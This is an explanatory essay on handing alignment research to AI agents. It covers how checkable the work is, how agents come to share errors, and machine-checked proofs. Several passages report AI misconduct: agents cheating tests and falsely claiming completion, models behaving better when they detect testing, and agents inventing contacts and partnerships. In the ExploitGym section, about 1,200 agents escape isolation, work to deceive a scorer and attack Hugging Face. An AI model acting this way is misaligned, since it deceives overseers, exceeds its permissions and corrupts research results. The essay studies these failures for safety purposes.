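# Checkable and uncheckable work in automated alignment research, and the risk of shared errors

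## Plans to hand alignment research to AI agents, and what makes research checkable

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to find out whether they do. It ranges from engineering, such as training a model to stop flattering its users or building a test that catches it lying, to questions closer to philosophy, such as what it would take to trust a system far more capable than its makers. The standard technique at present is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model toward the kind they rated highly. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever pointed out that this technique depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which they won't reliably be able to do with systems much smarter than they are.

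Several AI developers intend to give a growing share of this research to AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on their own by writing code, running it and reading the results. The developers mostly want to make the research faster. A human researcher proposes a method, runs the experiment, and then checks that the fix works elsewhere and hasn't damaged the model's other abilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe this slow loop as the bottleneck even for failures that researchers already know how to measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues for automating alignment work because agents are speeding up the rest of AI development and safety research has to keep pace.

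Somebody still has to check what the agents produce. A machine can do much of the checking for a proof or a program, but a person has to read and judge an argument that a new model is safe. Agents that work in large groups and read one another's results may all accept the same false conclusion. The question is whether this is most likely to happen where human checking is weakest.

### The handover plan since 2022

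Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, published an early version of the plan on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, on 29 March 2022. He called it "a minimal viable product for alignment", after the software term for the most basic version of a product worth releasing. He argued that people need to build one system that is capable and aligned enough to do alignment research, rather than solve alignment for every future system. That system can then help align its more capable successors. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things in parallel. A model could generate a hundred ideas, or a million, and people could pick the best.

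The plan depends heavily on that last step. It assumes that people find it easier to recognise a good alignment idea than to have one. Leike repeated this in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, "including alignment research". He replied to doubters that if people cannot judge a proposal even with an AI's help, they cannot judge other people's proposals either. That is a fair point, but it only shows that human research has the same problem. Picking the most convincing of a million proposals requires more reliable judgement than picking the best of ten, because such a large set will include some that are wrong in exactly the ways the reader overlooks.

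In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike, promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured to date, and gave it four years. The goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power. The team planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight), to study how training on tasks that people can judge carries over to tasks that they can't, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious structure inside the models. It would also train misaligned models on purpose, to see whether its methods detected them. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community, which made human judgement the final check.

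On a company livestream in autumn 2025, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki predicted that OpenAI would have systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first date. By "intern" it means a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The system due in 2028 would also be able to set its own research questions, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI expects such a system to work on alignment too.

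The intern still needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge success, and counted only tasks for which it could find a ground truth outcome, meaning the correct answer or a test that reliably tells correct answers from incorrect ones. The success rates therefore cover only the checkable part of the work and don't measure how agents do on the rest.

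Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a different measure on 17 September 2026. Raj's *AI is now building AI*, a report for Business Standard, gives the main figures. Anthropic rated its AI research and development on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4 ("leads"), the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Over 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or higher, and none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages.

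The 26 per cent covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, and alignment is probably a small part of that. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development, though Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort. Around 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors screened every action, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a human. Those monitors look for threats and for bad behaviour that builds up gradually, which is a different task from checking whether an agent drew the right conclusion from an experiment.

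The newest figures come from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and spent several months with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It concluded on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. It warned that its index may overstate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to verify. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam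 McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

OpenAI's success rates and METR's index both draw on work with a checkable outcome. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, now at Anthropic, gives a mixed picture of how much alignment research is like that. He says Claude already writes almost all of the research code, runs standard workflows mostly by itself, and reads most of the transcripts. But Anthropic's researchers spent a good part of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, and he isn't sure why.

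*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts research tasks by how well people can judge the results. It builds on an earlier distinction of Leike's.

A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. Writing the code for an experiment is a common example, because experts can check whether the program runs and computes the right average.

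A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Suppose an agent summarises a long transcript in which a model misbehaved. One reader wants the summary to show the moment where things went wrong, another wants every early warning sign, and neither could write down a rule that grades all summaries correctly. Still, most people would spot a bad summary if they had the transcript beside them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that writing in general is fuzzy too, but human feedback on it is reliable enough to train models with.

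A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task is one on which human judgement is systematically wrong, not just uncertain. Suppose a training method removes deceptive behaviour from a small model, and a developer wants to know what this implies for a much larger one. Experts will have opinions, but nobody can safely test them by putting the large model in a position to do serious damage. Averaging the opinions of more experts would reduce random errors, but not a bias they all share. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light, despite a lack of evidence. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up.

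Real projects mix these kinds of task, even projects that sound well defined. In automated red teaming, for example, an agent probes a model for bad behaviour and reports what it found, but it has to use judgement to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the result.

Choosing a score also takes judgement. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates empirical research (designing and running experiments) from conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and from direct work on making a particular system more aligned. He counts the design of benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, as conceptual research. In practice the same people design benchmarks alongside their experiments, and he thinks this is often the hardest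 part. So a project can look well-defined from the outside because somebody already did the conceptual work of choosing which score to improve.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes automated alignment research as a whole as a hard fuzzy task, but he is hopeful because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many parts of it. For some training problems they use a score called performance gap recovered, the share of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a fully supervised student that a method closes. For models in production they have automated audits. Elsewhere they could write a grading rubric, let agents optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard to cheat. Whether this works depends on how good such scores are.

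### What a check costs, what it misses and what it measures

Calling a result "checkable" conflates three properties of the check, and a check can do well on one and badly on another.

The easiest difference to see is how much time and labour a check takes. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, an agent trains a model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor and then reads its benchmark scores, so it can try many times. Expert reading doesn't scale that way. As agents at Anthropic write more code, human review of that code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The constraint could get tighter still at OpenAI, where, by the company's figures, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. At that ratio, researchers who did nothing but review would have roughly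 two and a half hours for each eight hours of agent work.

The miss rate, the share of wrong results that a check passes as right, also matters. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and the check never rejects a correct one, for simplicity. A check that misses 2 per cent of errors lets two through, while one that misses half lets 50 through. In the second case, about one in every 19 accepted results is false, and nothing distinguishes the false results from the correct ones.

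Measuring a miss rate requires the right answers, which hard-to-supervise tasks lack. Bowkis and colleagues suggest some ways around this. Researchers could use finished projects whose outcomes are known but too recent to be in the agent's training data. They could give non-experts a task that only experts can judge, and have experts mark the answers. Or one team could have agents hide errors in a body of papers while another team looks for them. Each method measures the miss rate on a stand-in task, and researchers must then judge how far it applies to the real task.

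The remaining property is whether the check measures the thing of interest or a proxy for it. Research on making models more capable does fairly well here, because the properties it aims at are generally easy to measure. In alignment, the thing of interest is whether a deployed model will behave well when it matters, which no one can safely observe in advance. Researchers instead use alignment proxies, which are things they can measure, such as a score on an honesty test.

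Automated auditing is a useful but limited proxy for alignment. One AI agent puts the model under test into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike calls this the best alignment metric available, but also "very imperfect". A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Anthropic found that one set of training data caused much of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, and removed that data. The model then became less aware of tests and less misaligned. This is decent evidence for Leike's best guess, that the model's audit scores were not mainly due to test awareness. It is weaker evidence about later models because, as he notes, current methods rely on people being able to read and understand what a model produces.

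A check can have some of the three properties and lack others. A proof checker costs almost nothing to run and hardly ever passes an invalid proof, but it tests only whether the theorem follows as stated, and the stated theorem may not be the one anybody needed. A panel of experts reading a safety argument addresses the right question, but it is expensive, and nobody knows how often it misses errors. A benchmark for deception is cheap to run and gives nearly the same score each time, but it may measure how a model talks about deception in tests rather than whether it deceives.

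### Honest error, and three claims to test

A scheming agent, one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, might sabotage alignment research by producing false results. Bowkis and colleagues set that danger aside and argue that research could still go badly wrong through honest errors that add up to a convincing but mistaken verdict on a new model. Developers would still face these errors even if they caught every scheming agent.

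The word "honest" has to be stretched a little to cover some of what agents do. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 claims to have finished in 29 per cent of samples, according to developers' figures that the paper cites. But an agent can do this without a hidden long-term goal, and under the paper's definition, isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking (raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure) doesn't make an agent a schemer. Such cases belong with ordinary mistakes here because in both, a false result reaches the reviewer and no agent is pursuing a secret plan.

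The worry about shared false conclusions can then be split into three claims, each of which could turn out false.

1. Errors survive more often where checks are weak. This sounds too obvious to test, but it could fail. Agents might make fewer errors on fuzzy work than on hard proofs, or reviewers might take more care when they know that no machine stands behind them. A cheap automatic score might also attract cheating that a human reader would never have let pass.

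2. Agents' errors are correlated, and they spread when agents share work. Errors are correlated when several agents make them on the same questions more often than chance would produce, as one would expect from copies of a single model. Spreading is a further step, in which an agent reads a colleague's mistake and adopts it. Sharing could also do the opposite, since a colleague who reads a result may find the flaw in it. Only a comparison between agents working apart and agents working together can settle which effect is larger.

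3. The two effects multiply. If they merely added up, group work would do about the same extra harm everywhere. If they multiply, it does little harm in front of a good check and a great deal in front of a poor one, because a check that misses one error in a hundred lets through only a hundredth of what a group wrongly agrees on, and a check that misses half lets through half.

The third claim matters most for the handover plan and is the hardest to support. A case with weak checks and many errors is evidence for the first claim only. Supporting the third requires experiments that vary both the quality of the check and how much the agents' errors are shared, and few published experiments do this. If the reviewer is a copy of the AI model that made a mistake, it is also liable to overlook that mistake. In that case, the correlation between agents raises the check's miss rate, so the two effects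 can't be treated as separate quantities and multiplied.

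## How cooperating agents come to share an error

Suppose that five agents, all copies of one model, study whether a new training method makes a chatbot more honest. The chatbot's score on an honesty test has gone up, but only because the method taught it to give shorter answers, which the test favours. The copies have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from the same data, so if one overlooks a possibility, the others probably will too. One agent writes in the group's shared notes that answer length doesn't explain the result, but it hasn't tested this. A second agent reads the note and designs its own experiment on the assumption that the note is correct. By the end of the week, four reports include the claim that length doesn't matter. The last agent counts them as four sources in agreement, although all four rely on the same untested note.

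In error reinforcement, agents who read one another's work adopt an error and grow more confident in it. This requires a channel, such as a chat, a forum or a memory file. But copies of a model can make the same mistake without communicating, which is enough to make their agreement misleading.

### Five agents and a yes/no question

In a simple example, five agents answer a yes/no question, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. A researcher accepts the answer only if all five agree.

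If the agents err independently, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, and the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵ = 0.32768. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is therefore

0.00032 / (0.00032 + 0.32768) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent. By insisting on unanimity, the researcher has turned an error rate of one in five into one in a thousand.

Now suppose that half the time the agents don't really answer separately. They share a single draw, as if one agent had answered for all five, and that draw is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Write c for the share of cases in which this happens and p for the error rate of a single agent. Then

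all five wrong: W = c·p + (1 − c)·p⁵ = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.00032 = 0.10016

all five right: R = c·(1 − p) + (1 − c)·(1 − p)⁵ = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.32768 = 0.56384

and the share of unanimous answers that are wrong is W / (W + R) ≈ 0.151, or about 15 per cent. The researcher would have no reason to suspect this. The five agents now agree in 66 per cent of cases, up from 33 per cent, so the group looks more reliable just as its agreement has become worth much less.

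Even if the agents share a draw in only one case out of ten, a unanimous answer is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. Adding agents doesn't help. With ten agents and c back at one half, a unanimous answer is wrong 18 per cent of the time. Ten agents drawing separately seldom all agree, so about nine in ten of the unanimous answers come from shared draws. The same arithmetic applies to five pieces of evidence as to five agents, which matters when a developer adds up the evidence that a new model is safe.

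If a check on the group's answers misses a share m of the wrong ones and rejects none of the right ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong becomes m·W / (m·W + R). A check that catches 95 per cent of wrong answers (m = 0.05) lowers that share from 15 per cent to 0.9 per cent, while one that catches 20 per cent (m = 0.8) lowers it only to 12.4 per cent.

| Share of accepted unanimous answers that are wrong | No check | Check catches 95% | Check catches 20% |
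|---|---|---|---|
| Agents err independently | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.08% |
| Agents share a draw half the time | 15.1% | 0.9% | 12.4% |

Shared draws add less than one percentage point when the check is good and more than twelve when it is poor. This is the multiplying effect in the third claim set out earlier, and it is easiest to see in the odds that an accepted answer is wrong, which are m × W/R. But the model can't count as evidence for that claim, because it assumes that the check misses shared errors as often as separate ones.

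The model makes other simplifications too. It allows only two answers, so any two agents that are wrong must agree, whereas independent mistakes on an open question would tend to differ. It treats every question as equally hard, but in practice a hard question trips up every agent, which is one way shared errors arise. The agents don't communicate, so they can't spread mistakes or point them out. The value of one half for c was chosen for illustration and not measured.

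### Mistakes that models have in common

Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, mostly on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard. For each pair of models, the study counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, they matched 60 per cent of the time, while random picks would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

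Random picking is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because many multiple-choice questions contain one tempting wrong answer that people taking the test separately would also tend to choose. Some of the models' agreement above that baseline therefore comes from the questions and not from anything the models have in common. This offers little reassurance about automated research, because research questions have tempting wrong answers too.

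Kim and colleagues found that mixing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with about 7 points more agreement on errors, and a shared base architecture with about 8 points more. On HELM, a shared developer was associated with only about 2 points more, while each standard deviation of extra accuracy in one of the two models was associated with 5 to 6 points more. Better models made more similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

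Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on about 81 per cent of questions even if they have nothing in common, so raw agreement says little. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

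CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their agreement above chance is about 42 per cent of the maximum possible, so their CAPA is 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. Across 130 models, sorted into five bands by accuracy and compared only with models from other developers, CAPA rose clearly with accuracy.

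The same paper tested the use of one model to mark another's work, which is how developers hope to check output that people have no time to read. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71 per cent of answers as right from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 per cent from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model scored ten points higher than the smaller Qwen model on the multiple-choice version of the test. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. In terms of the five-agent example, a judge from the same family has a higher m for the errors that the family shares. The finding is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without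 making it worse, which nobody knows how to do.

Most of the agents in an automated research group are likely to be copies of one model, and the best evidence on whether copies share errors is indirect. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B answer seven sets of test questions and took the most common answer as the group's. On arithmetic, a single copy was right 81 per cent of the time and the group 99 per cent, because the copies' errors were mostly random and the vote cancelled them out. On questions from professional medicine, a single copy was right 78.7 per cent of the time and the group 79.4 per cent. If the copies had erred independently, the group would have been right at least 93 per cent of the time, so they were evidently missing many of the same questions.

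Of the seven tasks, guessing which of two chatbot replies people had preferred was the closest to a fuzzy one. A single copy scored 48 per cent and the vote scored 49. Choi and colleagues prove that, with enough agents answering separately, a vote will almost always produce the right answer if each agent is more likely to give it than any other. By the same logic, if the agents lean towards a wrong answer, adding voters makes the group more likely to choose it. Agents will lean this way on a hard-to-supervise task if they have picked up the systematic bias of the people who trained them.

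### What happens when agents compare answers

Voting alone involves no communication between agents. In multi-agent debate, a popular technique, agents answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own for several rounds before a final vote. This is meant to help an agent that has made a mistake correct it after seeing a better argument.

Choi and colleagues ran five agents through two, three and five rounds of debate and compared the results with a plain vote on the agents' first answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the seven tests, a single agent scored 72 per cent and the plain vote 77. Debate in which every agent saw all the others' answers scored 74 per cent after two rounds and about 71 after three or five. With a small Llama model, debate scored 68 per cent after five rounds, compared with 62 for a single agent and 72 for the plain vote.

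They explain this with a simple model of an agent's beliefs. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to the tally for each answer it has heard. Suppose that five agents all start with a tally of four for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer, so that each is right 80 per cent of the time, and that each hears all five answers, including its own. On average, four of the five answers will be correct, which makes the tally eight to two, still 80 per cent. If all five are correct, it becomes nine to one, or 90 per cent. If two are wrong, it becomes seven to three, or 70 per cent. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the probability of a correct answer stays at 80 per cent.

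A process like this is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one. The theorem applies only when an agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it listens to, which is true at the start for copies that all hear one another. Under that condition, debate alone neither raises nor lowers an agent's expected correctness.

The agent also treats each repeated answer as new evidence. In the example, the tally doubled from five to ten in a single round, though nobody had learned anything new about the question. Because the tally keeps growing, the next five answers will move it less than the first five did, so an unlucky first round has a lasting effect.

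The experiments roughly support the theory. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round. If debate leaves each agent about as accurate as before but makes their answers more alike, the final vote cancels out fewer individual errors, and the group should end up close to the level of a single agent, as the Qwen group did. On arithmetic, however, Qwen scored 99 per cent with a plain vote but 67 per cent after three rounds of debate, well below a single agent, so the agents must have been talking one another out of correct answers. Choi and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which debating agents often converged on the majority's view even when it was a common misconception.

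Debate wasn't always worse than voting. When the researchers gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored about 84 per cent on the medical questions, compared with 82 for voting. With a larger Qwen model, the two methods scored about the same. All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and answering a test question is very different from running an experiment for several days.

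The most telling result comes from a variant that could not be used in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answer. Once an agent gave that answer, the researchers locked it in for the rest of the debate, so that other agents could learn from it but not argue it away. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71 per cent to 83, six points above the plain vote. Some of that gain would come from the repeated attempts alone, since an agent only had to be right once. Two other variants, which used the majority's answer in place of the correct one, beat ordinary debate on average but never the plain vote. Discussion thus helped these agents a great deal when they had access to the correct answers, but very little when they had to rely on their own opinions. This is some of the most direct support available for the idea that the quality of the check determines how communication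 affects errors.

### The contact list that never existed

AI Digest, an initiative that tracks AI capabilities, runs a long public experiment called the AI Village, where observers can follow how an invented fact spreads through a group of agents over days or weeks. Test questions can't show this. The agents come from several companies. Each has a computer, internet access and a memory that lasts from day to day, and they share a group chat. The project started in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day. It has since grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

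In spring 2025, the AI Village agents were trying to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person when o3, an OpenAI model, made up a list of 93 contacts. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the false belief that the list existed spread to every agent, and that each lost more than eight hours to it, which was at least four working days at the time. She attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement. According to AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the agents spent hours searching their shared drive for the file, and o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there. A Claude model wrote the timeline's narrative, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. Several human viewers told the agents that the list had never existed.

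The agents also came to a similar belief that the event's sign-up form had received responses that were then lost. A staff member had to tell them "categorically" that this was wrong. He suspected that one agent had hallucinated the responses and that all of them had then recorded the claim in memory. An agent that later finds such a claim recorded as fact in its own memory may have nothing to show that it began as another agent's guess.

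The agents in this group came from different companies, so shared weights can't explain why they all believed in the list. One agent made the error and the others adopted it. They tried what looks like an easy check, opening the file, but this couldn't settle the matter because a missing file would be expected whether the list had been lost or had never existed. The real sign-ups, by contrast, could be checked. Two days before the event, the agents thought they had no confirmed guests, until Claude Opus 4 opened the form and found eight.

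AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that the same project ran for a while on a budget that o3 had made up. The model started looking for a venue to spend it on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with one by email before learning that the price was $7,500, more than the made-up budget. Later in the year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and blamed faulty software, and its complaints led other agents to doubt their own computers.

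Most of this behaviour is better described as confabulation (stating a false claim as fact without intent to deceive) than as lying. AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Far more often, agents made false claims with no sign of intent. For instance, when agents sent emails to promote their projects, the Claude models invented partnerships with charities. According to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, GPT-5 did much the same in its seven emails, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful ones. It is hard to tell whether GPT-5 copied the habit or developed it independently.

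Sharing also helped the agents at times. In a contest to win as many computer games as possible, some agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied those choices and won more than they would have alone. Agents without a group chat stuck with the first game they tried. Here too, the agents could use a visible score to tell which claims were worth copying.

Tekofsky writes that the newer GPT-5.2 has not hallucinated resources the way o3 did, which spread false information for months before AI Digest removed it from the Village. Tekofsky calls the Village an existence proof and not a controlled experiment, because each model has only one running copy, with one history. It shows that a whole group of different models can accept something one agent made up, but not how often this happens.

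### Beliefs on a message board of 1,200 agents

A much larger case involved newer models. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within days. Around 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single unreleased research model.

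Much of what the agents did rested on a mistaken belief, although they knew they were breaking the rules. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved by permitted means, and within hours the group had found an improper shortcut to the answers. They concluded from the paper describing the benchmark that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had taken the shortcut. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers. Most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack began went into finding ways to deceive the supposed scorer. The attack itself seems to have been mainly a search for clues about how it worked.

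The agents probably came to share the error in both ways. Copies of one model that read the same paper are likely to draw the same conclusion from it, and the agents then passed that conclusion on through the board, stated more firmly. About ten hours after the board opened, the agent that had started it briefed a newcomer with the same task. It described the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL" without mentioning that this was an inference. The newcomer also learned from the briefing that its predecessor had already inspected some of the source code, and decided that it didn't need to check, so nobody was going to verify the predecessor's reading. The newcomer became the group's main coordinator and at its busiest sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

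The founder of the board made a smaller mistake that shows how imitation can look like independent support. Other agents found its messages and began to post in imitation, but the founder concluded that many of them had discovered messaging at the same moment.

The group was much better at correcting itself when trying to explain why the agents' computing environments restarted from time to time. An early theory was that they were running out of memory, but it lost support after other agents reported restarts when hardly any memory was in use. Another agent announced that the restarts came at regular intervals and urged one team of agents to prepare for the next wave. When the wave didn't arrive on time, other agents quickly pointed this out. Agents also corrected false alarms they had accidentally set off, and apologised for them on the board.

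The same agents, on the same board and in the same week, dropped false theories about restarts but kept a false belief about the scorer. The most obvious difference is that many agents saw the restarts and could compare notes, whereas an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it never saw its result and couldn't have told the others. Some agents tried to get around this by leaving scripts that would report to the board after their runs ended, but the most successful script revealed only the start of the command that ran the scorer. This fits the idea that shared errors last longest where checks are weakest, but the comparison covers only a few beliefs in one incident, and the belief about the scorer, unlike the theories about restarts, also had a published paper supporting it.

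The agents noticed that they couldn't always trust what they read. After one of them accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys, and together they signed 429 messages. A signature confirms who wrote a message but not that the message is true. In one case, an agent appears to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

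The investigation ran into a related problem. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5 per cent or so of the agents on the board. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. They would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of whichever agent's transcript they were reviewing. The investigators spot-checked what they could and, by their own account, had to defer to the agents for much of the rest.

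## Machine-checked proofs: OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Of all the research that AI agents now do, mathematics is probably the easiest to check reliably. An author can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program verifies every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of mathematical results from an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Some have Lean proofs and some don't, so the release shows the same model's work with and without the checker.

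### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps that they expect the reader to fill in. Lean doesn't allow gaps. This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ k, b = 2 * k) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
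```

The first three lines state the theorem that if a and b are each twice some whole number, then so is a + b. The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The last three lines are the proof. They name the two halves m and n, give m + n as half of the sum, and use omega, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, to show that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Omega must produce its own proof, which is checked by Lean's kernel, the small program at its core. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic, a definition or something already proved. If the proof had given m + n + 1 instead, omega would have failed and Lean would have reported an error.

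Suppose a thousand agents agree that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, and repeat this in their shared notes until it looks well established. To use this lemma in a Lean proof, an agent must first prove it, which is impossible because 1 + 1 = 2. Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof, however many agents believed the lemma. An agent could get around this by writing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or by adding the lemma as an axiom. But Lean warns about the placeholder and can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reviewer can spot either trick in seconds.

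In the earlier five-agent example, a check that missed one wrong answer in a thousand would cut the share of unanimous answers that are wrong from 15 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. Lean's miss rate for invalid proofs is probably much lower. Lean's kernel could have a bug, but other programs can check the same proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Independent mathematicians verified the steps with several proof checkers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, so an invalid step could have survived only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs.

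### The manuscripts with and without Lean proofs

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the published manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42 per cent of the main results have a formalised version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" and warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

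Within a day of that warning, on 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated a central argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which draws on reporting by Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

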